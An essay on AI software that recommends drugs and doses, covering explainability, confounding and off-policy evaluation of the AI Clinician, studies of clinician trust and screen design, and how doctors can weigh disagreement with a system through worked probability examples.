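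A doctor also has to justify her decision to other people. If she overrides the software and the patient gets worse, she appears to have ignored good evidence, whereas if she follows bad advice, she can cite the software's recommendation in her defence. She may start deferring to the software to protect herself, even when her own judgement is better. Chan, a philosopher at Lanzhou University, argues more broadly that using black boxes would compromise proper patient care.

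*Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) defends explanations even if they do not change what doctors prescribe. It argues that evidence-based medicine requires doctors to use research critically, and that without an explanation no one can verify that the advice rests on a correct reading of the guidelines and literature. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can appraise how a black box was built and tested, much as they appraise a drug trial.

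Evidence that a system works can justify adopting it, but is less useful to a doctor deciding whether a generally good system has missed something about a particular patient. If the patient once had a severe reaction to the recommended drug, the doctor needs to know whether the software had that information. She could find out from a list of the data it used, even if the rest of the calculation stayed hidden.

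### What the patient is owed

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, assume that software will eventually be more accurate and better informed than any doctor. Other things being equal, doctors would then have an obligation to follow it, as a general practitioner follows a specialist's reading of a scan. But good care also requires doctor and patient to share information and deliberate together, and a doctor who cannot explain why the software chose a drug has less information to share with the patient.

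They concede that a black box need not override a patient's values, because the software only advises and a patient who dislikes the recommended treatment can discuss alternatives with the doctor. Their objection is about understanding. If a patient asks why drug A is better for her than drug B, and the doctor replies, "The software is right more often than I am," she has a reason to believe the recommendation but still doesn't know what drug A is better at, or whether the advice depends on something in her record that she knows is wrong.

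Sources differ on how much explanation a patient needs before she can agree to treatment. *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings* (2025) treats explainability as essential to any medical procedure, because every procedure involves informed consent. Durán and Jongsma think the doctor has to explain what the treatments would mean for the patient, but not the algorithm. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, counts rigorous validation as one of the things that make an autonomous choice possible.

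Ordinary practice suggests that patients can consent to treatment without a full explanation. They agree to treatment for conditions that doctors call "idiopathic", meaning that no one knows the cause, and Blackman and Veerapen compare unexplained software with diagnoses of this kind. A patient choosing between two drugs needs to know the likely benefits, the harms and the alternatives, and very few would choose differently after learning how a neural network had weighted their potassium level.

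Patients can still have a moral claim to reasons that would not change the choice of treatment. Suppose the software advises against an expensive drug for one patient and recommends it for another with the same disease. The first patient may want to know that the advice was based on her kidney function rather than her postcode. She could not learn this from good average results, because a system can help patients overall and still treat some of them unfairly.

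Validation also does not establish which result the system is designed to achieve. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, makes this point about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorted cancer treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended, and ranked them by disease-free survival. Suppose drug A gives patients with an advanced cancer an average of 14 months, four of them with severe nausea, and drug B gives 11 months with almost none. A system that ranks by survival would put A first for everyone, and a trial that measured survival would confirm the ranking. A patient who wanted to feel well at her daughter's wedding might still be right to choose B.

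*Should we be afraid of medical AI?* replies to McDougall that her argument fails to distinguish giving advice from making the decision, and that machine learning could make treatment more personal. Durán and Jongsma add that the fault is offering too little choice and has nothing to do with opacity. They are right about opacity, because a fully readable system could still pursue the wrong goal and a black box could let each patient set her own.

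McDougall's concern still holds despite these replies, because a ranked list influences the conversation before the patient has said anything. She proposes software that uses the individual patient's values to shape the ranking from the start. Even without such software, a label such as "ranked by expected survival" would let the doctor and patient know that other goals might lead to a different order. The AI Clinician's only goal, for example, was survival at 90 days, so the values it assigns to treatments don't account for how disabled a survivor might be.

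### The outcome that no one observes

All the arguments for relying on results assume that someone has established them. Establishing them is harder for treatment than for diagnosis, because no one ever observes how a patient who took drug A would have done on drug B.

Researchers can compare patients who took A with patients who took B, but doctors do not choose drugs at random. In the invented records below, A is the better drug and doctors tend to save it for their sickest patients.

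| Patients | Survived on drug A | Survived on drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 190 of 200 (95%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Severely ill | 480 of 800 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All | 670 of 1,000 (67%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |

Drug A does better in both groups, but B appears to do better overall by 15 percentage points because most of the patients who took it were less ill to begin with. This distortion is called confounding. A model trained only on the bottom row would recommend B to everyone. If all 2,000 patients had taken B, 1,400 would have survived, compared with 1,550 if they had all taken A.

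Testing the model on new patients from the same hospital would not reveal that its recommendation is wrong, because its prediction would still be accurate. The model predicts that 82% of patients on B will survive, and about 82% do as long as doctors keep choosing drugs in the same way.

Once the model has data on how ill each patient was, it can compare patients who were similarly ill and recommend A. Hospital records include some of this information, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, but often omit that the patient looked grey or that an experienced nurse was worried about him. If such impressions influenced the choice of drug, some confounding will remain however many records the model is trained on.

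### The asthma rule

The best-known example of a readable model exposing this kind of error comes from 2015 work by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues. They wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. The predictions would have guided treatment, since hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home.

A neural network gave the most accurate predictions. But a simpler method, applied to the same records, produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors would find that alarming, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern arose because hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the prediction to send these patients home, they would have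 lost the care that lowered their risk.

No one could have found the problem from accuracy scores, because patients with asthma also survived more often in the records used for testing. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but no one could see it in the network. Caruana and colleagues preferred models that showed how much asthma contributed to the predicted risk and let doctors correct that contribution.

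Defenders of black boxes can reply that the model correctly predicted what it was trained to predict, which patients die under current care, and that the mistake was using it to predict who would die without that care. They would therefore state exactly what a system is for and validate it for that use alone. That is good advice, but someone has to notice that the two predictions differ, and in this case people noticed because they could read the rule.

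The rule was also easy to catch because it contradicted what doctors know. In the simulation by Carriero and colleagues, a link between insulin and kidney disease was just as misleading but looked plausible. Making a model readable therefore helps people catch strange-looking errors more than the plausible ones that confounding often produces.

Investigation can find problems in a black box too. Hackstadt, in *Beyond Explainability*, describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis that a 2021 investigation found to perform worse than its maker had claimed. The model relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a sepsis test. Hackstadt, a student intern at Santa Clara University's ethics centre, would put rigorous validation first and readable models second, and would use added explanations only to audit a model as a whole.

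### Judging a policy from old records

The AI Clinician's advice differed from what doctors had done, so its makers could not count how many patients treated that way had survived. Instead, they used off-policy evaluation to estimate from existing records what would have happened if doctors had followed the advice.

The usual approach gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy, especially if doctors rarely gave that treatment to similar patients. For a patient with several treatment decisions, the weight is

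*w* = product over all decisions of (probability that the new policy gives this treatment ÷ probability that doctors gave it)

The estimated result is the weighted average of the outcomes. In the invented records, one possible policy is to give everyone drug A. Doctors gave A to 20% of the less ill patients, so each less ill patient who received it counts 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times. They gave it to 80% of the severely ill patients, so each severely ill patient who received it counts 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times. Patients on B count zero times.

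Estimated survival = (190 × 5 + 480 × 1.25) ÷ (200 × 5 + 800 × 1.25) = 1,550 ÷ 2,000 = 77.5%

This is the right answer. But if the records did not show how ill the patients were, everyone on A would get the same weight and the estimate would be 67%. The method removes confounding only to the extent that the records include the factors that led doctors to their choices.

Estimating survival under a policy also requires enough patients whose treatment matched it. The AI Clinician recommends doses at up to 18 steps per patient. If doctors agreed with a policy 70% of the time, independently at each step, they would agree at all 18 steps for 0.7¹⁸, or about 0.16%, of patients. That is 16 out of 10,000 patients, and one more death among them would lower estimated survival by about six percentage points. More patients would match in practice because real doses tend to stay the same from one step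 to the next. But doctors agreed with the AI Clinician less than 70% of the time, which would reduce the number of matches.

The system's less common recommendations are the hardest to defend. In almost a third of its patient states, hardly any patients had received the recommended treatment. Doctors probably had a reason for treating those few differently, and if that reason is missing from the records, the system's estimate of the dose's effect may include differences between patients that existed before treatment. Averaging measurements over four hours can also hide whether a patient's blood pressure fell before a drug was given or recovered because of it.

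Komorowski and colleagues also reported, in support of the system, that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. But a bad policy could pass the same test. A rule that no one should ever receive a vasopressor would kill people if applied to everyone. Yet because doctors mostly give these drugs to patients who are dangerously ill, mortality would be lowest among the patients who never received one, and whose treatment therefore matched the rule.

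The AI Clinician's advice may still be good, but the records cannot show whether patients would live longer if doctors followed it.

### What randomisation adds

A randomised trial solves the problem by assigning the advice at random. Patients who look grey and patients who worry the nurses are then about equally common in both groups, even if no one records these signs. If more patients survive in the group whose doctors saw the recommendations, the recommendations are the likely cause. The INSPIRE trials randomised whole hospitals.

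Such trials are expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 30% to 28%, researchers would need about 8,000 patients in each group, and more if they randomised hospitals instead of individual patients. Off-policy evaluation is still useful for deciding which systems to test in a trial, because it can rule out poor ones without exposing patients to them.

A good trial would make the demand for explanations much weaker. It would measure the combined effect of the software, the doctors' trust in it and their mistakes in using it, which no explanation can do. But the result would be an average for the hospitals and the version tested. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A hospital elsewhere would have to check its own results after adopting a system, and again when the maker updated the model or doctors changed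 how they treated the disease.

### Who needs reasons, and for what

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "explanation" as one thing that everyone needs. For example, a system that recommends chemotherapy doses may have done well in a trial. The doctor using it still needs to know how its dose compares with the one she would have given, and which facts about the patient it used, so that she can tell whether it missed a heart failure diagnosis made last week. She does not need to follow the calculation.

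Her patient needs to know what the dose is meant to achieve, what harm or burden it may cause and what else he could choose. He also needs to know if the system is designed to prolong survival when his own goal is to stay out of hospital. He is also entitled to ask why he is being treated differently from someone with the same cancer.

An explanation of a single dose is nearly useless to the hospital buying the system. The hospital needs trial results from patients like its own, and people with the time to search the whole model for patterns like the asthma rule. A readable model makes that search easier. If a black box has done clearly better in trials, though, the hospital would need a strong reason to turn it down.

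An investigator looking into a death from an overdose has the greatest need for a faithful explanation, because they must find out what caused that particular recommendation. Good average results cannot establish that. The investigator needs the data the software received, the version that ran and the dose it displayed, and must be able to rerun the software with one value changed. If correcting a mistyped weight brings the dose back to normal, the hospital knows what to fix.

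## How should a recommendation and its reasons be presented?

Clinicians say they want reasons. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 doctors, nurses and other staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important. While 79% agreed that understanding AI's outputs increases their trust, only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Many probably want reasons so they can check the advice, and one emergency physician described their approach as "trust, but verify".

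Three-quarters of the respondents would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill one. But five doctors and advanced practitioners interviewed about a sepsis case saw little use for software in routine steps, such as choosing an antibiotic in an uncomplicated case, and were more open to it for complex decisions. Both views make sense, since a doctor may most want help with the decisions where bad advice would do the most damage. Only 22 of the 57 respondents had used AI in their clinical work, so most were judging software they had not used in practice.

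*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, by Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, reports interviews with 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses about warnings that a patient is getting worse. Half of them wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional. They cared more about accurate alerts than accurate explanations, and most were untroubled when two methods gave different reasons for the same alert. However, every alert they saw was correct, so they might be less tolerant on a ward, where no one knows in advance whether an alert is correct. One senior doctor would use such a tool to decide whom to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses.

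In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), psychologists at a Danish online clinic tested a model that matches patients to therapy programmes. They liked seeing the factors for and against each prediction, but would rely on the model only for low-risk screening. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues interviewed 16 HIV clinic staff, who wanted predictions that led to an action. Graphs in the study's prototype numbered the patient's visits instead of dating them, and the researchers think this may have lowered the prototype's ratings for explainability.

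Designers should not treat these wishes as proof of what works. Strong and colleagues found that 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust relied mainly on self-reports. According to Jackson and colleagues, clinicians with more trust in a system consistently accept more of its advice, yet they often cannot tell its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. A display that raises trust could therefore lead them to accept more mistakes.

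### Ignoring, following and negotiating

In a 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records and watched 24 intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system use its treatment advice. Each clinician thought aloud on a video call while choosing fluids and vasopressors for four patients from real records. The researchers picked moments when the system disagreed with what doctors had most often done.

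The clinicians saw no recommendation for the first patient. For the second, they saw a recommendation in plain text, and for the third, a feature attribution as well. For the fourth, they saw a chart of five possible treatments, ranked by the system's score and coloured by how often doctors had chosen each one.

Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it included the feature attribution than when it was text alone. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% with no advice. With only 24 decisions per display, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The attribution was also incomplete, because it showed why the software had placed a patient in a group but not why that group should receive the recommended treatment.

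The clinicians responded to the advice in four ways. Seven ignored it, often because they were already confident in their own plan. Two relied on at least part of it for every patient. Three considered it as a whole, accepting it when they were unsure and rejecting it when they were not. The largest group, twelve, took some parts and changed or postponed others.

One negotiator accepted a vasopressor and added fluid. Another agreed that the patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and see what happened over the next couple of hours. A third had already decided to give fluid and was glad to let the software suggest how much. A screen that offers only "accept" and "reject" would not properly record any of these responses. Letting doctors accept the drug, the dose and the timing separately would be more useful.

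The clinicians could not use some of the advice in the form the system gave it. The system might suggest 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Four hours was also too long to commit to a risky treatment. Eleven clinicians wanted more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs. When a doctor disagrees with the software's advice about fluid, it might be most helpful for the screen to name a test that could settle the question.

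### One treatment or several

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that software should usually give evidence for and against the options a person is considering, instead of recommending one. For a depressed patient with insomnia and obesity, the software might show that mirtazapine can help with sleep but often causes weight gain. The doctor and patient would then decide which matters more. Miller accepts that recommendations may be best in some cases, such as decisions made at scale.

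*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared giving people a recommendation with giving them evidence for and against each option, in general decision experiments. People given the evidence decided more accurately and relied less on the software, but they were slightly more likely to reject help they should have taken.

A 2026 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues gives less support to this approach. They asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose treatments in up to six complicated sepsis cases. Five specialists had already scored every possible choice. For all but one case, each physician saw one of three kinds of advice.

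| Advice shown | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians made significantly better choices when shown a single recommendation than when shown options to avoid. The single recommendation's advantages over no advice and over options to consider could be due to chance. But it is striking that physicians did so well with it, because the recommendations in these cases were mostly poor.

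They seem to have done this by adjusting the advice. The treatments formed a grid of fluid and vasopressor levels, and physicians who received a poor recommendation often chose a neighbouring square, which was usually a much better choice than one further away. Physicians shown several options tended to pick one of them, whether the options were good or bad. Those shown options to avoid rejected some good treatments because the software had wrongly warned against them. The single recommendation also carried risks, since physicians chose the exact treatment recommended about 19 percentage points more often than they would have unaided, with no clear difference between good and poor advice.

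This result may not carry over to a choice between drugs. A doctor who thinks a recommended dose is too high can give a little less, but there is no option halfway between ceftriaxone and cefepime. A sensible compromise might be for the software to recommend one drug and compare it with the one the doctor was about to prescribe. She would then have a clear suggestion and the evidence on her own choice, without a long list.

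In the experiment, less directive advice did not protect physicians, although earlier research had suggested it would make them think for themselves. Twenty-three of the physicians shown what to avoid commented that they would rather see what to do. But the experiment compared different content, not two wordings of the same advice, so it is limited evidence on how firm the wording should be. A doctor can question a description such as "the risk of a resistant infection is 3%", but can act more quickly on "give ceftriaxone". The INSPIRE prompt included both an estimate and a suggestion, and designers have no good reason yet to drop either.

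### Before or after the doctor chooses

Showing the software's recommendation before the doctor chooses a treatment can save time, but she may never form a view of her own. If she chooses first, she can compare her choice with the recommendation, but she may defend her choice and ignore the software.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote a plan for each case, then saw the AI's advice and revised their plan. In cases that belonged to a specialist, their plans met 30.2% of evidence-based recommendations before they saw the advice and 60.4% after. The physicians adopted many of the tests and safety checks the AI suggested, but one rejected its advice to start levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before a confirmatory test. Because none of the nine saw the advice before writing a plan, the study cannot show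 which order is better.

The order matters for the software as well. The title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) states its main finding. The study is about diagnosis, and its instructions tell the language model to pause and ask whether the clinician wants to share an assessment first. If the clinician declines, the model prepares its own ranked list of diagnoses, with evidence for and against each. When software gives a second opinion on a drug, it should work out its suggestion before it receives the doctor's.

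A doctor using an ordering system commits to a choice when she enters an order. The software can then compare that order with an estimate that does not depend on it, without adding any steps.

### Confidence, and when to say nothing

Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 clinicians, six of whom wanted to know how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased. The Danish psychologists saw certainty as a violin plot, which is widest at the most likely values, and this display matched their expectation that some cases would be ambiguous. Kelly and colleagues warn that a model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction. Showing confidence helps only if it matches how often the system is right. A hospital can check this, for example, by counting how many patients with an estimated 5% risk of a resistant infection turn out to have one, which should be about 5%.

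The screen also has to show what the number refers to. A 3% risk of *Pseudomonas* does not mean there is a 97% chance that ceftriaxone is the best drug, since the patient might, for example, be allergic to it.

One physician in the 2026 sepsis experiment complained about "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Such output is frustrating but may be accurate. If two antidepressants have nearly equal scores, the screen should show that neither is clearly favoured, and the patient can choose based on the drugs' side effects.

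Software can also withhold advice for patients it is not equipped to help, but those patients are hard to recognise. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues used the past records of 6,928 patients to estimate how well their model's advice would have worked. It seemed better than the doctors' decisions overall, but its advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments varied widely. The advantage shrank little for patients who were most severely ill by a standard score, so withholding advice for the sickest patients would have excluded many of the wrong ones. These estimates have all the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation.

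Showing no recommendation isn't automatically safer, either. The physicians in the experiment made at least as many optimal choices with one weak recommendation as with no advice. And if the screen is blank, a doctor may assume that the software checked her order and found nothing wrong. It would be better to display a message such as "No suggestion: this model was not tested in pregnancy", so that she knows no check took place.

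### Links to trials and guidelines

Doctors often justify a suggestion to each other by citing research. In *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023), Qian Yang and colleagues built a tool that imitates this. It used GPT-3, an early language model, to find relevant studies and summarise them briefly. Healio's *AI offers medical advice to clinicians like a colleague* (2023) reports that the team made prototypes for neurology, psychiatry and palliative care. The screen showed the patient's details and the AI's suggestion, followed by the studies and their summaries. According to *When do doctors trust the AI's recommendation* (2023), doctors preferred this evidence to an account of how the AI worked.

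The Emory interviews gave a similar result. Of the 11 people who compared mock alerts about intravenous fluid, seven preferred the fuller explanation with a link to the study, and two more wanted a brief message with a link. Darla and colleagues caution that the alerts differed in several ways at once.

People may like links to sources without opening them. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite an experiment in which participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own study, 208 online workers checked factual claims and could open the evidence on the same screen. The workers rated the evidence the most useful information available, but used it less when a written explanation was also there. Neither study involved medicine, but the findings suggest that a screen should state the main result of a trial and the kind of patients in it, since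 a doctor in a hurry may read nothing else.

A citation can show that a drug works without explaining why the software chose it, because the cited trial may have played no part in the choice. A language model that searches for studies to support a suggestion will nearly always find some. A doctor would learn more from seeing the best study for the suggestion and the best one against it.

### Asking why the doctor refused

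Some systems prompt doctors for a reason when they override advice. This could make them reconsider, and the hospital could learn from their answers what the software is missing. If twenty doctors report that their patients were recently given antibiotics elsewhere, the hospital knows which records to obtain.

If a tired doctor can accept a recommendation with one click but must type a sentence to refuse it, she has a reason to accept that is unrelated to the patient. She may also type just a full stop to get past the box. For most advice, an optional list of one-tap reasons should be enough, and a hospital could require a written reason only for something like a tenfold overdose.

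With well-targeted prompts, the time involved is small. Doctors in the INSPIRE pneumonia trial kept their original order for 4,127 patients in 29 hospitals over 15 months. At ten seconds each, giving a reason would have taken

4,127 × 10 ÷ (29 × 15) ≈ 95 seconds per hospital per month

It is less certain to improve decisions. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a Japanese study of diagnosis, ten physicians had to judge case by case how far to trust the software. They diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for ten physicians who did not have to make that judgement, a difference that could be due to chance. Their judgements of the software were right only 61.5% of the time, and asking them to reflect did not give them the information they needed to judge it well.

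### A screen for an antibiotic order

Suppose a doctor orders cefepime for a 68-year-old woman who has come into hospital from home with pneumonia. The software disagrees, and a small panel opens:

> **Suggested: ceftriaxone instead of cefepime**
>
> Model estimate of *Pseudomonas* risk: 3 in 100. Suggestions appear below 10 in 100.
>
> On record: no resistant bacteria in earlier cultures, no antibiotics in the past 90 days, no allergy to either drug.
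>
> Not available: records from other hospitals.
>
> [Switch to ceftriaxone]  [Keep cefepime]  [More]

Selecting "More" shows the trial results, the facts that would change the estimate, and how often the estimate has been right in this hospital. The table lists the support for each element.

| Element | When it appears | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion after the doctor's order | At once | Part of the INSPIRE prompt; no comparison with earlier advice |
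| One alternative, with a one-click switch | At once | Tested as part of the INSPIRE prompt |
| Estimated risk | At once | Tested as part of the INSPIRE prompt |
| Threshold for the suggestion | At once | Reasoning |
| Facts used and records missing | At once | Reasoning |
| What would change the estimate | On request | Reasoning |
| Trial results with a link | On request | Clinicians' stated preferences |
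| Local accuracy of the estimate | On request | Reasoning |
| One-tap reason for refusing | After "Keep cefepime", optional | Reasoning |
| Scores for all 50 or more variables | Left out | No clear benefit from simpler versions in prescribing experiments |
| Paragraph written by a language model | Left out | Reasoning, from tests of whether such text is faithful |

The INSPIRE trials tested their elements only together. The first screen shows which records are missing so that the doctor can see where she may know more than the software, for example about antibiotics given elsewhere.

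A doctor needs to know that the figure is a prediction and not a laboratory result, and the words "model estimate" make that clear without mentioning AI. Eight of the 11 people in the Emory interviews preferred an alert that did not mention AI, and some were tired of the term.

A screen for choosing an antidepressant would need a different balance, because the choice is usually less urgent, the patient is there to take part in it, and side effects may matter more than a small difference in expected benefit. The first screen could compare two drugs on sleep, weight and sexual side effects, and a later one could show the predicted benefit.

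### When more explanation stops helping

Adding information to a screen can take attention away from other things. In the 2023 sepsis study, Sivaraman and colleagues found that clinicians rated cases about one point harder, on a seven-point scale, when they saw the chart of alternatives than when they had no advice. One doctor had assumed that a recommendation depended on the pressure in the patient's central veins, but saw a kidney measurement listed instead and tried to guess why. Extra thought about a patient can be useful, but this effort went into understanding the software. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), which tested different levels of explanation with 28 clinicians in breast cancer detection, also warns that explanations can have adverse effects.

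Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, five of them wrong, and each has a full explanation that takes 30 seconds to read. Reading all the explanations takes 50 minutes. If that lets doctors catch two more errors, it takes 25 minutes of reading for each extra error caught. That is worth it to prevent a dangerous overdose, but a long time to spend avoiding a slightly second-best antibiotic.

If doctors instead read a five-second summary each time and open the full explanation only for the 20 recommendations they doubt, the reading takes about 18 minutes in total. This saves time, but they will miss any error that looks ordinary in the summary. The summary should therefore contain the facts most likely to expose a mistake. Another line is worth adding only if its contents could change the doctor's order.

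Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as users learn how well it performs. Paying less attention to explanations is efficient until a patient is unusual. A doctor who has seen the antibiotic panel fifty times will probably look only at the drug and the risk. If half of the next patient's records are missing, the panel should highlight the line that reports this and leave the others plain.

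## What can a clinician do when the system suggests a drug they would not have chosen?

Under current professional guidance, a doctor may refuse a drug that software suggests. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, quote several examples. The American Medical Association's 2024 principles say a human should be able to override a model's output, with few exceptions. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance also says clinicians should have this power, and a 2025 international guideline in the *BMJ* calls for ways to overrule predictions "when necessary".

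Pozzi and colleagues object that such wording leaves the doctor to work out when overruling is necessary. A doctor who dislikes software could use the wording to justify rejecting good advice. Overriding a system can also cause injury, as it did in 2015, when five people were seriously hurt on a British rollercoaster after staff overrode a computerised safety system. Pozzi and colleagues found little documentation of similar accidents with medical AI, so the rollercoaster accident illustrates the risk but isn't evidence about prescribing. A doctor who can refuse a suggestion still has to decide how much weight to give it against her own choice.

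### Is the software a peer?

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally well placed to answer it. On the equal-weight view, a peer's opinion counts as much as your own, so you should become less confident when a peer disagrees. On the steadfast view, you can sometimes reasonably keep your original opinion.

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, apply the equal-weight view to second opinions. They write about diagnosis, but the argument also applies to drugs. Two qualified doctors looking at the same evidence are peers, and a doctor who rejects a colleague's opinion should be able to justify doing so. Usually they can settle the disagreement by exchanging reasons.

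A doctor can't argue with most software, because her argument can change the output only by changing the data. But she can't simply ignore the output, because a second opinion is meant to check the first. Kempt and Nagel conclude that the burden of proof shifts to the doctor and that software, however accurate, is not a peer. They doubt that feature attributions solve the problem, since the doctor has to interpret the listed features using her own assumptions.

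In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about diagnosing melanoma, some clinicians treated AI as a very knowledgeable colleague and others as a less expert one. One patient interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* saw its advice as more data, like a reading from a heart monitor, rather than as a second opinion.

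The patient's comparison with a thermometer is helpful. A thermometer is not a doctor's peer and gives no reasons, but a reading of 39.5°C should change the mind of a doctor who thought the patient had no fever. Software with a good track record can likewise provide evidence without giving reasons. Kempt and Nagel are right that a track record is too general to settle a particular disagreement, but the doctor can start from the record and adjust for what she knows about this patient.

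Some conflicts between doctor and software come from an error, and correcting it settles the matter. The doctor may have forgotten that the patient had already tried a drug, or the software may have read a weight of 80 kg as 8 kg. In the meaningful disagreements that remain, both choices are defensible and the doctor can see what evidence might support the software's choice. Requiring her to see that evidence may be too strict, though, because a system could be right about a pattern that no doctor has noticed. She would then have only the system's track record to judge it by.

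### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose there are two possible drugs and one is right. The doctor chooses correctly for 70% of patients and the system for 80%, and their errors are independent. They can disagree in two ways:

System right, doctor wrong: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

Doctor right, system wrong: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

The doctor and the system disagree about 38 patients in every 100, and the system is right about 24 of those 38, or 63%. This is lower than its usual 80% because disagreements exclude the many cases in which both are right. If the doctor knows nothing else, she should still switch to the system's drug.

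Now suppose that the system lacks a decisive fact, such as a recent bleed, and is only 50% accurate for patients like this one. If the doctor is still right 70% of the time, the system is right in

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 30% of disagreements

She should now keep her own choice. The system's overall accuracy has hardly changed, but it no longer describes this patient.

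The doctor's 70% is also an average. Suppose she is 90% sure about a particular patient, and is right 90% of the time when she feels that sure. The chance that the system is right then falls to about 31%. But few doctors have records that show how often they are right when they feel that sure.

The doctor's errors and the software's are often correlated. The doctor and the software may rely on the same wrong kidney result, or the software may have learned from prescriptions by doctors who share this doctor's habits. The table compares the first example with one in which the doctor and the software are each as accurate as before but make more of their mistakes on the same cases.

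| Out of 100 patients | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
| Only the system right | 24 | 15 |
| Only the doctor right | 14 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 15 |
| *System right when they disagree* | 63% | 75% |
| *Both wrong when they agree* | 10% | 19% |

When the doctor and the system tend to make the same errors, they disagree less often, and the doctor has more reason to defer when they do disagree. Their agreement is also less reassuring, because it is wrong almost twice as often as it would be if their errors were independent.

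The more probable answer is not always the better choice, because one mistake may do more harm than the other. Suppose that wrongly giving the system's drug would do twice as much harm as wrongly giving the doctor's. If the system is right in 63% of disagreements, the expected harms are:

Following the system: 0.37 × 2 = 0.74

Keeping the doctor's drug: 0.63 × 1 = 0.63

The doctor should switch to the system's drug only if the chance that the system is right exceeds two-thirds. In this case it does not, so she should prescribe the drug she chose herself, even though it is probably the wrong one.

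Prescribing rarely involves a choice between one right option and one wrong one. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the doctor and the system may both be wrong, or both partly right. A lower dose or a shorter course may then be better than either original choice.

### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor may proceed if the software confirms her diagnosis, but another physician has to give an opinion if it contradicts her. They compare the software to a trusted colleague who gives a dissenting opinion and then dies before anyone can discuss it. They argue that the doctor should not simply adopt that opinion, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

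In the example with independent errors, suppose the second doctor is also right 70% of the time, makes her own independent errors and has the deciding vote. The number of patients who get the right drug is

56 + (0.7 × 38) ≈ 83 in 100

The first doctor would make 80 right choices if she always deferred to the system and 70 if she never did. The rule leads to about three more right choices than always deferring, but it requires 38 consultations.

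Doctors could also get around the rule by looking at the software's answer first and then fitting their own to it. Kempt and Nagel foresee this in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) and suggest software that only reacts to a choice the doctor has already made, along with an appeal to professional ethics.

Jongsma and Sand (2022) object in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. Two doctors may reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and a doctor can't find out why software agreed with her. If she must consult another physician when she disagrees with the software, they argue, she must also do so when she agrees, and the software would then make care slower instead of faster.

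Agreement can affect how a doctor feels about her plan. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how clinicians use AI information in treatment decisions, one participant had decided not to give fluid and felt "a little reassurance" after seeing that most clinicians had done the same. Other participants who had not yet made a plan adopted the AI's.

Despite this objection, it makes sense for a colleague to review disagreements first. In the example with independent errors, the clinician and the system are right 90% of the time when they agree, while neither is right in more than 63% of disagreements. The risk of shared errors is a reason for the hospital to review a sample of agreements later, but it doesn't justify having a second doctor check every one.

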